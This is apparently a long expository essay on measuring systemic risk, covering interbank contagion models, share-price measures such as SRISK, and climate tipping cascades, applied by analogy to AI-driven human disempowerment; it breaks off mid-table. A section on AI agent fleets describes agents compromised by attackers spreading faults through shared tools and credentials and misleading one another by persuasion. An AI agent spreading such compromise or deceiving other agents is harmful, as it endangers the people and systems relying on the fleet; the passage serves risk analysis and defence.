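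The economist Craig Furfine (2003) built an unusually good dataset of overnight loans between American banks from payment records of early 1998, by matching each payment with a slightly larger one in the opposite direction the next day. Even if lenders lost 40% of what they had lent to failed banks, the failure of the most important borrower would have brought down only a handful of other banks, which held less than 1% of the banking system's assets.

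Helmut Elsinger, Alfred Lehar and Martin Summer (2006) used a more realistic shock than the unexplained failure of a single bank. They simulated market changes and loan losses that hit all Austrian banks at once, and solved the Eisenberg–Noe equations for each simulated outcome. Most failures happened because banks held similar assets, and few because one bank's failure caused another's. Contagion was rare, but when it occurred, it could wipe out a major part of the banking system.

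Upper (2011) surveyed the simulations in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and similarly concluded that contagious defaults seemed unlikely, though researchers could not fully rule them out, and that they could cause a substantial fraction of a banking system to fail. Upper had reached almost the same conclusion in an earlier version, published on 22 August 2007, two weeks after Goldman's 25-sigma days.

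The reassuring result made sense because banks that lend to many others rarely have enough at stake with any one of them for its failure to bring them down. Regulators have since capped a bank's exposure to any single counterparty at 25% of its core capital, under an international standard from 2014, so one default alone cannot use up that capital.

Other reasons had to do with the method. Most countries had no record of individual loans between banks, only each bank's total lending to other banks and total borrowing from them. Researchers often estimated the individual loans by spreading them as evenly as the totals allowed. This could hide the few large loans most likely to bankrupt a lender. The simulated banks also did nothing but absorb losses as other banks failed.

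### How much the links add

Better data on individual loans might not have changed the conclusion much. In *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, Young and Glasserman (2014) derived a limit on the harm that unpaid debts can do, which can be calculated with almost no knowledge of the network.

Call the share of a bank's debts that it owes to other financial firms β. When the bank falls one euro short, β of that euro lands on other financial firms and the rest on depositors and other outsiders. If no bank has a β above some maximum, β⁺, the original euro can lead to at most

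1 + β⁺ + β⁺² + … = 1 / (1 − β⁺)

euros of unpaid debt across the system. For X and Y, β is 0.5 and the limit is 2, which is why their shortfalls of 10 grew to 20. Among 90 large European banks, the estimated β had a median of 0.12 and a maximum of 0.43, so a euro of shortfall could lead to no more than €1.76 of unpaid debt.

To find out how much the links add on average, Young and Glasserman compared the banking system with an imaginary one in which the same banks have the same net worth but no links. If all banks have outside assets of the same size and quality, and each has a probability δ of failing through its own losses, the links raise expected losses by at most

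δ / (1 − β⁺).

With δ at 1% and β⁺ at 0.43, that is less than 2%. The result holds even if the banks' losses are correlated, but it requires thin-tailed losses, so it does not cover fat-tailed distributions like the one under which a 25-sigma day is conceivable.

A simple example shows why the number is so small. A mortgage company has $100 million of mortgages and a net worth of $5 million, and it owes $95 million to an investment bank that also has a net worth of $5 million. A $5 million loss on the mortgages wipes out the mortgage company, but the loss must exceed $10 million to bring down the bank too. If the smaller loss has a probability of 1%, the larger one has a probability below 0.01% under the loss distributions that Glasserman and Young use in this example. Contagion is therefore less likely than two such firms failing independently.

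The links matter more when banks differ greatly in size and when the first bank to fail has borrowed heavily from other financial firms. Default costs can also abruptly change how losses spread. Suppose that for each euro by which a failed bank's assets fall short of its debts, default costs destroy another γ euros. Losses fade as they spread if (1 + γ) × β⁺ is below 1, but can escalate if it is above 1. With β⁺ at 0.43, γ reaches this threshold at about 1.33.

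The same approach lets a supervisor rank banks from their own accounts, without a map of the network. The ranking uses Glasserman and Young's contagion index, which is the most that a bank's failure could cost other financial firms, leaving out default costs. For a bank with outside assets of 100, a net worth of 5 and half its debts owed to other financial firms, the index is 0.5 × (100 − 5), or 47.5. That bank cannot bring down any group of other firms whose combined net worth is greater than 47.5.

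### Runs, forced sales and lost confidence

If unpaid debts do so little damage, they can't be the main explanation for the 2008 crisis. Lehman's bankruptcy did directly cause losses at the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that held Lehman debt and had to close. But investors then also pulled money out of funds that had lent Lehman nothing. Banks and companies relied on those funds for short-term loans, and lenders everywhere began to hoard cash. Glasserman and Young write that the days after the bankruptcy look "more like a funding run than a cascade of defaults".

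AIG, the insurance company, came closer to the standard picture. It had guaranteed banks against losses on pools of assets, including subprime mortgages. In many cases the losses never became large enough to trigger a payment, but as the assets lost market value, payments became more likely, and the banks demanded collateral that AIG could not supply. The US government rescued AIG, and the banks got their money. So nobody knows how far an AIG default would have spread, and backtesting the default models against 2008 partly means testing them against a crisis that governments interrupted.

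Withdrawals in a run can grow as they pass from bank to bank, in a way that losses from a default cannot. Glasserman and Young illustrate this with a model by Gai, Haldane and Kapadia (2011). Bank C has 10 in spare cash and has lent 100 each to A and D. When B withdraws 50 that it had lent to C, C needs another 40, so it could recall 20 from each borrower. If C fears that worse is coming, it may recall the whole 200, turning a withdrawal of 50 into one of 200. In simulations with this extreme response, adding links between banks first raised and then lowered the probability of a funding crisis, but made any crisis that occurred more severe.

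Forced sales spread losses between firms that have never lent to each other, through the same endogenous risk as in the ten funds example. A loss of confidence can spread losses without any sale or default. Doubts about one bank reduce the market value of its debts, which other banks hold as assets, so those banks look weaker too. Glasserman and Young consider this one of the most important ways the network amplifies risk.

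An earlier paper with the same title, Gai and Kapadia's *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2008), calls financial systems "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion may be very improbable but extremely widespread when it happens. They add that a system that has survived large shocks won't reliably survive the next one, which may strike at a weaker point. On this view, the quiet years before 2007 gave little support to the reassuring simulations.

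### DebtRank and distress before default

In the Eisenberg–Noe model, a bank that has lost 99% of its capital is harmless to its creditors, because it can still pay them. Stefano Battiston and colleagues (2012) built DebtRank to capture the harm that a weakened bank does before it fails. They give each bank a distress level h between 0 (healthy) and 1 (in default), and update it in rounds:

hᵢ(t) = min{1, hᵢ(t − 1) + Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ hⱼ(t − 1)}.

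Wⱼᵢ is the amount bank i has lent to bank j, divided by bank i's capital and capped at 1. The sum covers only banks that first became distressed in the previous round. Each bank therefore passes on its distress once, which prevents the same loss from circulating forever. A bank's DebtRank is the share of the system's economic value that its distress affects, excluding the initial shock.

Suppose bank A loses 40% of its capital. Bank B's loan to A equals half of B's capital, so B's distress becomes 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Bank C's loan to B equals 80% of C's capital, so C's distress becomes 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If the three banks are the same size, the DebtRank of this shock is (0.2 + 0.16) / 3, or 12%. In the Eisenberg–Noe model, B and C would lose nothing, because A still pays its debts in full.

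Battiston and colleagues applied the measure to data on $1.2 trillion of emergency loans that the US Federal Reserve made to financial institutions between 2008 and 2010. The 22 institutions that received most of the money formed a tightly connected group, and at the peak of the crisis all of them were systemically important. Even small shocks scattered across the group could have set off a systemic default. Battiston and colleagues concluded that regulators should worry about institutions that are "too central to fail" as well as those that are too big.

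The loan data, however, show only what banks owed the Federal Reserve, so Battiston and colleagues had to infer what banks owed one another from the shares they held in each other, which is a rough proxy. The form of the update rule is also a guess. Under it, when a borrower loses 40% of its capital, its lenders treat 40% of their loans to it as lost, although a bank with 60% of its capital left will usually repay in full. But each bank can pass on distress only once, which leaves out later rounds of damage. DebtRank probably exaggerates the effect of mild distress, while Eisenberg and Noe's model omits it, and neither group had data that could show where the true effect lies between the two.

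### From ecosystems to banks

Some of the interest in networks after the crisis came from ecology. Many ecologists once assumed that ecosystems with more species and more links between them were more stable. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, tested the idea on a mathematical ecosystem with random links. Each species is at its equilibrium number, and xᵢ is a small disturbance to species i:

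dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ.

The first term pulls each species back towards equilibrium. The second adds the influence of the others. There are S species, a share C of the possible links exist, and the strengths of those links, the b's, are random numbers with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. May showed that in a large system disturbances almost certainly die out if

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly grow if it is greater than 1. Take 100 species, each linked to a tenth of the others, with σ at 0.3. The expression comes to 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, and the system is stable. With 125 species it is 1.06, and the system is unstable, although no single link has become stronger.

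Real food webs are not random, and the pattern of their links affects their stability. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang (2012) found that large systems are much more likely to be stable if their links pair predators with prey, so that one side gains when the other loses. Pairs of species that help each other make instability more likely. The relationship Kulveit and his co-authors describe between companies and governments, in which each speeds up the other's automation, is closer to mutual help.

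In 2011 May and Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, applied this thinking to banking. Without trying to estimate σ or C for banks, they argued that complexity can destabilise a system even if it makes each part look safer. A bank reduces its own risk by spreading its money over many kinds of asset, but if every bank does so in the same way, they will all be in trouble at the same time. Haldane and May recommended larger capital cushions, especially for the biggest banks, and a more modular system with firebreaks to stop failures from spreading. Epidemiologists use similar reasoning when they vaccinate the people who would infect the most others.

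In a comment published alongside their article in Nature, the physicist Neil Johnson warned against making policy by analogy. The most important difference between banks and ecosystems is that bankers look ahead. A lender who expects a borrower to fail withdraws immediately, whereas a fish does not leave a food web because it expects its prey to become scarce. The links in May's equation are fixed, but in a banking crisis they change as people react to the crisis. Foresight can also help, since a cautious lender may reduce its exposure years in advance.

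Banks also differ from species in that governments have often rescued them, and banks that count on rescue take more risk. Haldane and May acknowledged that government had shaped finance in this way and had tended to favour the largest institutions over the fittest. Their broad advice holds up despite these objections, because larger buffers and barriers to contagion help whether or not people panic. The objections are a much more serious problem for a stability threshold calculated from links measured in calm years.

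### Populations of AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, apply these ideas to AI in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They study a "fleet" of AI agents built on the same underlying model. Agents are systems that act as well as answer questions. If one agent in the fleet is compromised, perhaps by an attacker who tricks it, the fault may spread to others through shared tools and passwords.

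If each agent has c links on average, and the fault crosses each link with probability q, the branching ratio β is c × q. This is the number of further agents that each compromised agent would compromise on average at the start. (It is a different quantity from the β for banks.) In a large fleet with random links, an outbreak stays small if β is below 1. Above 1 it can reach a share S of the fleet, where

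S = 1 − e^(−βS).

| Branching ratio | Share of the fleet that a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Close to 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.6 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

With ten links per agent, the first two rows differ only in whether the fault crosses a link 9% or 11% of the time, so predicting an outbreak near the threshold requires a very precise estimate of q. Dividing the fleet into isolated segments limits outbreaks without requiring such a precise estimate. With a ratio of 2 and four equal segments, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most about 20% of the fleet, although an attacker who starts one in every segment can still reach the full 80%.

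Agents can also mislead each other in ordinary language. Nagaraj and Lee treat this as a second set of links, whose branching ratio adds to that of the first. A fleet with a technical ratio of 0.8 would pass a safety check, but if persuasion contributes another 0.4, the total is 1.2 and almost a third of the agents are at risk. Adding the ratios assumes that an agent persuaded by another then spreads the fault by both routes. If it can spread only the persuasion, the larger ratio, here 0.8, determines whether the fleet is safe, and this one is.

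Their second main result doesn't depend on contagion. It uses Vasicek's shared factor again, with the agents' common model in place of the economy. In their example, each agent causes an average harm of 0.15 in ordinary times, and a common shock adds 1 with 3% probability. The expected harm is 0.18. The average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.15 + 0.03/0.05 × 1, or 0.75, however many agents there are.

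Using different models does not necessarily solve the problem. If agents copy each other more under stress, they will fail together even without a shared model or a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee admit that nobody has tested whether AI agents behave this way. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models played a trading game. The models followed the crowd less than human professionals had, but began to follow it when instructed to maximise profit. How much agents herd may therefore depend on the instructions their owners write.

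Nagaraj and Lee chose all these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real systems. Their contagion result also assumes that links are random and that a fault crosses each one independently. They describe calibration as largely unsolved, because an entire history may contain only one fleet-wide failure or none. More data of the same kind might not be enough, because when many agents fail together, totals alone cannot show whether the cause was a shared flaw, a fault that spread, or agents reacting to each other.

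### No map of human influence

Nagaraj and Lee's outbreaks begin when an agent goes wrong, but gradual disempowerment could happen without that. The nearest equivalent to infection would be the competitive pressure to automate. One could define a branching ratio for this too, as the number of other firms that each automating firm pushes to automate. But firms would also automate because AI had become cheap, and a count of automating firms would not distinguish the two causes. Elsinger, Lehar and Summer could separate common losses from contagion only because they had data on what the banks owned and owed.

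*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) cautions that each domain has its own structure of interaction, and that the structure of a financial collapse probably occurs nowhere else. Banking suits network models unusually well because debts have an amount, a due date and a named creditor, all in the same unit, and a bank fails when its losses exceed its capital. Influence, by contrast, has no agreed unit. If a ministry hands its benefit decisions to an AI system, there is no accepted way to measure how much influence citizens have lost, how much of that loss passes on to elections or the press, or how much they could lose before they could no longer reverse it.

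Even in banking, data on the links between institutions was often missing when people needed it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that before Lehman's bankruptcy there was "no way to know who would be owed how much". Researchers who did have good data had mostly mapped loans, while much of the damage in 2008 came through runs and lost confidence. Someone who carefully recorded which jobs AI had taken over could similarly miss how people were losing influence, if they were losing it mainly through politics or culture.

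Young and Glasserman's limit requires only one figure per bank, the share of its debts owed to other financial firms. A more modest goal would be to find a comparable figure for governments, which might be the share of a government's revenue that depends on people's work. This share could help rank governments by how exposed they are. It would not give a probability of disempowerment, nor would it put an upper limit on the damage the way β⁺ does, because nobody has shown how a fall in the share affects what governments do.

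Haldane and May's remedies transfer to AI disempowerment more easily than any of the numbers, since firebreaks and spare capacity don't require a precise estimate of the danger. Government rescue is harder to transfer. The US government could save AIG's creditors because it was outside the network of debts and could create money, but Kulveit et al. argue that the state is one of the systems that may fail.

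## Measures of systemic risk built from share prices

Few countries had a full record of what their banks owed one another, so after 2008 some economists turned to the banks' share prices, which are public. If a bank's shares fall hardest when the whole market is falling, or if other banks tend to have their worst weeks when that bank has its own, there may be a connection that balance sheets don't show. CoVaR, marginal expected shortfall and SRISK all use this idea. Economists have since tested these measures on crises going back to 1873 and found them fairly good at identifying vulnerable banks but poor at predicting crises.

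### What the measures estimate

Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier devised CoVaR, which is the Value at Risk of the whole financial system on the condition that one bank is in trouble. "In trouble" means that bank i has just lost an amount equal to its own VaR. At the 95% level, CoVaR is the loss for which

P(system's loss > CoVaRᵢ | bank i's loss = VaRᵢ) = 5%.

A large CoVaR may only mean that the system is always risky, so Adrian and Brunnermeier subtract the CoVaR for a week in which the bank's result is typical (its median). The difference is

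ΔCoVaRᵢ = sᵢ × (VaRᵢ − medianᵢ).

The slope sᵢ comes from a quantile regression, which fits a line through unusually bad outcomes instead of average ones. Suppose a bank's weekly VaR is 10%, its typical week brings no gain or loss, and the slope is 0.4. Its ΔCoVaR is then 4 percentage points, so the system's bad-week loss is 4 points larger when this bank has a bad week rather than a typical one. Exposure ΔCoVaR reverses the roles and estimates how much larger the bank's bad-week loss is when the system is in trouble.

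Marginal expected shortfall, or MES, is the average loss on a bank's shares when the market falls past some threshold C:

MESᵢ = −E(Rᵢ | Rₘ < C).

In *Systemic Risk Measures*, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024) treat a severe crisis as a market fall of 40% in six months, which corresponds to weekly falls of about 10%. Ten years of prices contain few such weeks or none. Slides by Acharya and colleagues show that they therefore calculate the market's average loss in such a week from a bell curve. They multiply that loss by the bank's beta, the percentage by which its shares usually move when the market moves 1%, to get the bank's marginal expected shortfall (MES). With an average market loss of 11% and a beta of 0.75, MES is about 8.2%. Multiplying by √24, for 24 weeks, gives an expected loss of about 40% over six months, called the long-run MES (LRMES). The market's loss is the same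 for every bank, so on any given day this version of MES ranks banks exactly as their betas do.

SRISK converts that percentage into money. It is the capital a bank would lack after such a crisis:

SRISKᵢ = k × Dᵢ − (1 − k) × Wᵢ × (1 − LRMESᵢ).

D is the bank's debt, W the market value of its shares, and k the share of its assets that it should fund with its own capital. Suppose a bank has debt of $950 million, equity of $50 million and a capital requirement of 8%, and its shares are expected to lose 40% in a crisis. Its equity would fall to $30 million and its assets to $980 million. It would need 8% of those assets, or $78.4 million, in capital, so it would be $48.4 million short. The formula gives the same result, since 0.08 × 950 − 0.92 × 50 × 0.6 = 76 − 27.6 = 48.4. But the bank was already $30 million short before the crisis, because 8% of its original $1 billion in assets is $80 million.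 Most of its SRISK therefore comes from its debt, and the expected fall in its shares adds only $18.4 million.

| Measure | Assumed condition | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | One bank has a very bad week | How much larger the system's bad-week loss becomes |
| Exposure ΔCoVaR | The system has a very bad week | How much larger the bank's own bad-week loss becomes |
| MES | The market falls past a threshold | The percentage the bank's shareholders should expect to lose |
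| SRISK | The market loses 40% in six months | The capital the bank would lack |

All four measures are conditional, so two analysts would calculate the same SRISK even if one put the chance of a 40% market fall next year at 1% and the other at 20%.

None of these measures establishes causation. ΔCoVaR supposedly measures a bank's contribution to everyone else's losses, but a bank could have a high ΔCoVaR because it owns the same assets as the others. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025), in a revised version of *Systemic Risk Measures*, call it "a tall order" to separate contagion from shared risks using share prices. This may not matter much for ranking banks, because a supervisor would want to watch the bank in either case.

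### Eight panics in New York

The United States has had few banking crises since it introduced deposit insurance in the 1930s, so there is little recent data to test the measures on. *Back to the Future* (Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues, 2017) tests them on 92 banks between 1866 and 1933, a period that included eight panics, in 1873, 1884, 1890, 1893, 1907, 1914, 1921 and 1931. The New York Clearinghouse, an association of the city's banks, published its members' accounts every week, and the paper combines these with share prices copied by hand from an old financial newspaper.

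Without insurance, depositors who doubted a bank withdrew their money, so the fall in its deposits is a reasonable sign of how much trouble it was in. For each panic, Brownlees and colleagues calculated ΔCoVaR and SRISK one, three and six months before it began, using only the previous five years of data. They then checked whether the banks with the highest values later had the largest share of the withdrawals.

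In all but two of the panics, the match between the rankings and the withdrawals was unlikely to be due to chance, and rankings from six months before a panic matched nearly as well as those from one month before. Fourth National Bank, which cleared cheques for a broker heavily invested in railways, lost more deposits than any other bank in 1873. Before that panic it ranked first by SRISK and seventh by ΔCoVaR. National City Bank ranked first on both measures before the panic of 1914, when war in Europe drew gold out of New York, and out of that bank in particular.

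Ranking the banks by size matched the withdrawals about as well as either of the new measures. When Brownlees and colleagues controlled for size, debt, volatility, beta and VaR together, SRISK still improved the predictions, but ΔCoVaR did so only if they left out VaR. So SRISK seems to add something to what a supervisor could have learned from older statistics, while ΔCoVaR seems to add rather little.

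SRISK ranked banks by capital shortage more accurately than it predicted the size of the shortages. In most of the panics, each extra dollar of predicted shortage went with about two dollars of actual shortage, though in 1931 the ratio was close to one. One reason is that the predictions assumed a market fall of 10%, and the market could fall further in a panic. A supervisor could have used the predictions to decide which banks to inspect, but not how much money to set aside for a rescue.

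To test whether the measures could predict the panics themselves, Brownlees and colleagues averaged or added them up across all the banks and checked whether a rise preceded a fall in the city's total deposits. It did, but the measures improved very little on other predictors. In 1907, ΔCoVaR was correlated with deposits in the wrong direction. Both measures also moved sharply in years without widespread trouble. In the published version of *Back to the Future* (2020), Brownlees and co-authors describe them as "only somewhat effective at predicting financial crises". This admission is more convincing because Brownlees helped invent SRISK.

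Another weakness, shown by the panic of 1907, is that the measures cannot reveal danger at institutions outside the data. The panic started among trust companies, which were lightly regulated rivals of the banks and mostly did not belong to the Clearinghouse. Frightened customers moved money from the trusts into Clearinghouse banks, so a regulator who watched deposits at those banks would have thought the system fairly stable. The measures could still rank some of the Clearinghouse banks. National Bank of Commerce, which had lent to a failing trust, ranked first both by SRISK and in withdrawals.

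### Stress episodes from 1895 to 2023

Acharya and Brunnermeier, who helped create MES and CoVaR respectively, worked with Pierret to test the measures on past crises. Their 2024 paper covers 16 episodes between 1927 and 2023, and the 2025 revision covers 21 from 1895 onwards. They dated each episode by how far interest rates on corporate bonds rose, calculated the measures for the quarter before it began, and looked at how each financial firm fared during it. Firms with higher values generally had more volatile shares and lower returns. Banks with higher values also lent less and earned less.

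The statistics from Acharya and colleagues show the difference between ranking and predicting. Among firms other than banks, a high ΔCoVaR went with higher volatility, as expected, when they compared firms going through the same episode, but with lower volatility when they compared firms across all the episodes together. The measures tend to be low before a crisis because markets are calm then. A firm about to enter a severe crisis may therefore look safer than one about to enter a mild crisis, while still looking riskier than other firms entering the same crisis.

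Even the best combination of share-price measures explained only about 4% of the differences in banks' volatility within an episode, and 1% of the differences in their returns. The measures did much better in severe crises. An extra percentage point of ΔCoVaR was associated with 2.95 points of extra volatility in the Great Depression and the crisis of 2007–2008, but with only 0.14 points in the other episodes, and that smaller association could easily be due to chance.

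Acharya and colleagues also tried to predict which banks would fail within a year, whether or not there was a crisis. Between 1959 and 2023, 51 of 1,131 banks failed or needed official assistance. The table shows how often each measure would be higher for a randomly chosen bank about to fail than for a randomly chosen one that was not (random guessing would give 50%).

| Measure in Acharya and colleagues' 2024 test | Failing bank has the higher value |
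|---|---|
| SRISK, relative to the bank's market value | 91% |
| Market leverage (assets divided by the market value of equity) | 89% |
| Exposure ΔCoVaR | 68% |
| MES | 65% |
| ΔCoVaR | 57% |

Market leverage alone predicts failures nearly as well as SRISK, so most of SRISK's success comes from the simplest part of its formula. That success also depends on late warnings, since SRISK rises sharply in the last three quarters before a failure, when shareholders may already have noticed the problem. In the 2025 version, SRISK predicted failures one year ahead better than a model that used only the banks' accounts, but the accounts did better three and five years ahead. Combining accounts with share prices worked best at every horizon.

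A score of 91% is also less impressive when failures are rare. In these data, about six banks in 1,000 were within a year of failing at any given time. A supervisor using a measure this accurate would probably have to flag 150 or more sound banks to catch five of those six. Even a bank near the top of the ranking would be unlikely to fail within a year.

### Noise, disagreement and calm markets

Critics had doubted the measures from early on. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2011), in *Model Risk of Systemic Risk Models*, compared MES and CoVaR with plain VaR and judged their signal "highly unreliable" because it depended too much on the choice of model. They later found, in *Model risk of risk models* (2016), that different models give similar readings in calm periods but diverge when markets are in distress, which is when supervisors most need them. Pasieczna-Dixit (2025), in *How reliable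 are systemic risk measures?*, still reports estimates of MES and ΔCoVaR for large European banks that vary by more than 65% of their average value.

The measures also rank firms differently. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2015), the European Central Bank (ECB) compared six ways of ranking 113 financial firms in the European Union between 2002 and 2013. On one day in June 2012, the SRISK ranking explained only 20% of the variation in the ΔCoVaR ranking. Some difference is reasonable, since a bank can be very exposed to a crisis without doing much to spread one. But the rankings were least similar in December 2006, months before the financial crisis began, when those based only on share prices had diverged from those that also used the banks' accounts.

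The example bank shows how this can happen. Suppose a boom doubles the market value of its shares to $100 million, while its debt stays at $950 million. Its SRISK falls from $48.4 million to 76 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.6, or $20.8 million. If the calm market also lowers the model's estimate of how much the shares would lose in a crisis to 30%, SRISK falls again, to $11.6 million. A ranking based on the bank's accounts would not change in either case.

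In *The information in systemic risk rankings*, the work behind the ECB's comparison, Nucera, Schwaab and colleagues (2016) propose combining the rankings into one. They use principal components, a method for finding the weighted mixture that best captures what the rankings have in common. This should cancel out errors peculiar to one measure, but not errors that several measures share, such as those caused by overpriced shares. The ECB doubted that the combined signal was strong enough for targeted supervision, but suggested that growing disagreement between the rankings might itself be a warning.

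Acharya and Brunnermeier defend the measures but largely accept that these reflect the calm before a crisis. With Pierret, they argue that a supervisor can still use the measures to find the most vulnerable firms once trouble starts, and that the official capital ratios were more misleading before 2008, when they made banks look well protected. They also expect share prices to be harder for banks to manipulate than accounts. The 2024 paper nonetheless claimed that the measures had predicted stress over time as well as across firms. The 2025 revision drops this claim and describes the approach as "not designed to forecast crises".

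This is a fair defence of using the measures to rank banks, but not of using them to estimate a probability. It also largely fails to address the noise, because a measure can be informative on average across thousands of firms and still rank a particular bank wrongly. The evidence supports using the measures to choose which banks to examine more closely, but not to decide whether a crisis is coming.

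### What an AI version would need

A similar measure for gradual disempowerment would need a stated shock and a list of things to rank, such as countries, industries or ministries. The shock might be that AI becomes able to do most office work at a tenth of today's cost within five years. A measure like MES would rank countries by how much influence their people should expect to lose. A measure like ΔCoVaR would rank institutions by how much influence people would lose elsewhere if they first lost it in that institution. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right about coupling, the second ranking is more valuable, but nobody has the data to estimate it.

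An equivalent of SRISK would also need a safe minimum. For example, a government might get 60% of its revenue from taxes on people's work before the shock and 25% after it. If governments stay responsive to their citizens only while that share is above 40%, this one would fall 15 points short, but with a minimum of 20% it would have no shortfall. Bank supervisors can choose a capital requirement and enforce it, but nobody knows what the minimum for a government would be, or whether there is one.

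Share prices would be a poor substitute for data on influence. They are informative about banks because shareholders lose money when a bank fails. But a company that replaces all its staff with AI might become more valuable, so its share price could rise while people's influence over it disappeared. Wages would be a better measure, since they would probably fall if employers needed people less, but they reflect little of people's influence over elections or culture. Prediction markets could in principle price disempowerment directly, though so far their questions cover only narrow versions of it. Any of these prices could also suggest very low risk during a long period of relative disempowerment, while people were still comfortable, as share prices did in 2006.

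The lack of past AI crises is harder to work around. Brownlees and colleagues could test their rankings because New York had eight panics in six decades and deposit records showed which banks had suffered. The closest equivalent for AI would be a set of smaller losses, such as those in towns whose main employer automated or at welfare offices that handed decisions to software. Researchers could rank these places in advance and check later where people had lost the most say. But ΔCoVaR predicted volatility well in the two worst crises and hardly at all in the milder ones. An AI ranking might do the same, so failing on small cases would not prove it useless for a large one. Even if it succeeded on small cases, it might not hold if the economy, the state and culture all changed together.

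## Models of climate tipping cascades

Climate scientists have even fewer past failures to test their methods on than bank supervisors do. Ice cores and sediments suggest that ocean currents and ice sheets have shifted dramatically before, but nobody measured how one shift affected the next. Researchers have therefore asked experts for their judgement and run simple equations millions of times. In one prominent model, 61% of simulations contain a major change by 2 °C of warming. Almost all of that figure can be calculated by hand from two of the model's input temperature ranges, although it looks like a probability.

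A tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which a system moves to a different state and stays there even if the pressure falls slightly. The Greenland ice sheet is a standard example. As it melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so beyond some temperature the loss would sustain itself.

### What the experts would bet

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, questioned 52 experts between October 2005 and April 2006. They asked about five changes, each defined by its end state:

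- The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, loses at least 80% of a key deep-water flow.
- Greenland becomes largely ice-free.
- The West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates and leaves an archipelago.
- At least half of the Amazon rainforest turns into grassland, savannah or seasonal forest.
- The Pacific shifts towards lasting El Niño conditions.

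The experts had to judge whether warming by 2200 would trigger each change, meaning start it or make it inevitable, even if it then took thousands of years to unfold. The questions covered low, medium and high warming, so all the answers are conditional on the level of warming. Nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities.

The other 43 gave ranges, which Kriegler and colleagues interpret as betting prices. For a ticket that pays $1 if warming triggers the melting of Greenland, an expert with a range of 0.2 to 0.7 would pay at most 20 cents and would sell for no less than 70 cents. At any price in between, this expert would rather not bet. Someone with a single probability of 0.45 would buy at any price below 45 cents and sell at any price above it. Experts can express complete ignorance with a range from 0 to 1.

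Such a range does not mean that every probability inside it is equally likely. If it did, the expert could average them to get 0.45 and would have a single betting price.

A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale. Kriegler and colleagues combined them by averaging the answers of the experts who knew most about each change, first with equal weights and then with each expert's weight allowed to vary from zero to twice the equal weight. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes.

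| Warming above the level in 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, uncertain weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| More than 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper bounds were close to 1 in every case but one, so they ruled out almost nothing. The lower bounds are more informative. Even with the cautious weighting, the experts as a group would have paid 56 cents for the ticket under high warming. That is hard to reconcile with some economic assessments of climate damage at the time, which in effect treated such changes as remote.

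Participation was voluntary, so worried experts may have been more likely to take part. Asking about a disaster can also make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues tried to reduce this second bias by letting experts combine a lower bound of zero with a high upper bound. Experts gave a lower bound of zero in 71% of cases for low warming but only 10% for high warming.

In the questionnaire, experts also estimated how much triggering one change would multiply the probability of another. For the effect of Greenland's melting on the AMOC, their answers went as high as ten. A factor like this can't be the same at every temperature, because the initial probability rises with warming, and ten times 20% is more than 100%. Kriegler and colleagues knew this, but asked for a single range for each pair of changes to keep the task manageable.

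### From multipliers to an equation

The most detailed climate models are too slow to simulate ice sheets, oceans and forests interacting over thousands of years, millions of times over. Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, used a much simpler model with four elements, leaving El Niño for a separate check. The state xᵢ of each element follows the equation

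τᵢ × dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ³ + xᵢ + 0.385 × ΔT/Tᵢ + d × Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ/10) × (xⱼ + 1).

The cubic part, −xᵢ³ + xᵢ, gives each element two stable states. Without warming or links, these are xᵢ = −1, the pre-industrial state, and xᵢ = +1, the tipped state. The element can also balance at xᵢ = 0, but the slightest push sends it toward one of the stable states.

The third term is the pressure from warming, where ΔT is the warming since pre-industrial times and Tᵢ is the element's threshold. As the world warms, the untipped resting point moves up from −1. When ΔT reaches Tᵢ, the term equals √(4/27), or about 0.385, the resting point disappears at about −0.58, and the element moves to the tipped state. Slight cooling doesn't bring it back, because the tipped state is still stable.

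The functional form has implications that nobody derived from studying ice or trees. For instance, if Greenland's threshold is 1.5 °C, the equation without links between tipping elements implies that a melted Greenland would refreeze only once the world was 1.5 °C colder than in pre-industrial times, because the cubic is symmetric. This is not a problem in this study, because Wunderling and colleagues only raise the temperature.

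The τᵢ on the left-hand side sets how slowly the element changes. The table lists the values for the four elements, with the threshold ranges that Wunderling and colleagues took from earlier research.

| Element | Threshold range | Typical time to tip, at 4 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.2 °C | 4,900 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 0.8–5.5 °C | 2,400 years |
| AMOC | 3.5–6.0 °C | 300 years |
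| Amazon rainforest | 3.5–4.5 °C | 50 years |

The last term of the equation is the coupling. While element j remains at −1, xⱼ + 1 is zero and j has no effect on the others. Once it has tipped, xⱼ + 1 is about 2 and j pushes on every element it has a link to. The number sᵢⱼ sets the strength and direction of each link, and d scales all the links together. There are seven links:

| Link | Strongest value of s | Physical reason |
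|---|---|---|
| Greenland to AMOC | +10 | Meltwater weakens the current |
| AMOC to Greenland | −10 | A weaker current carries less heat north |
| Greenland to West Antarctica | +10 | Sea level rises |
| West Antarctica to Greenland | +2 | Sea level rises |
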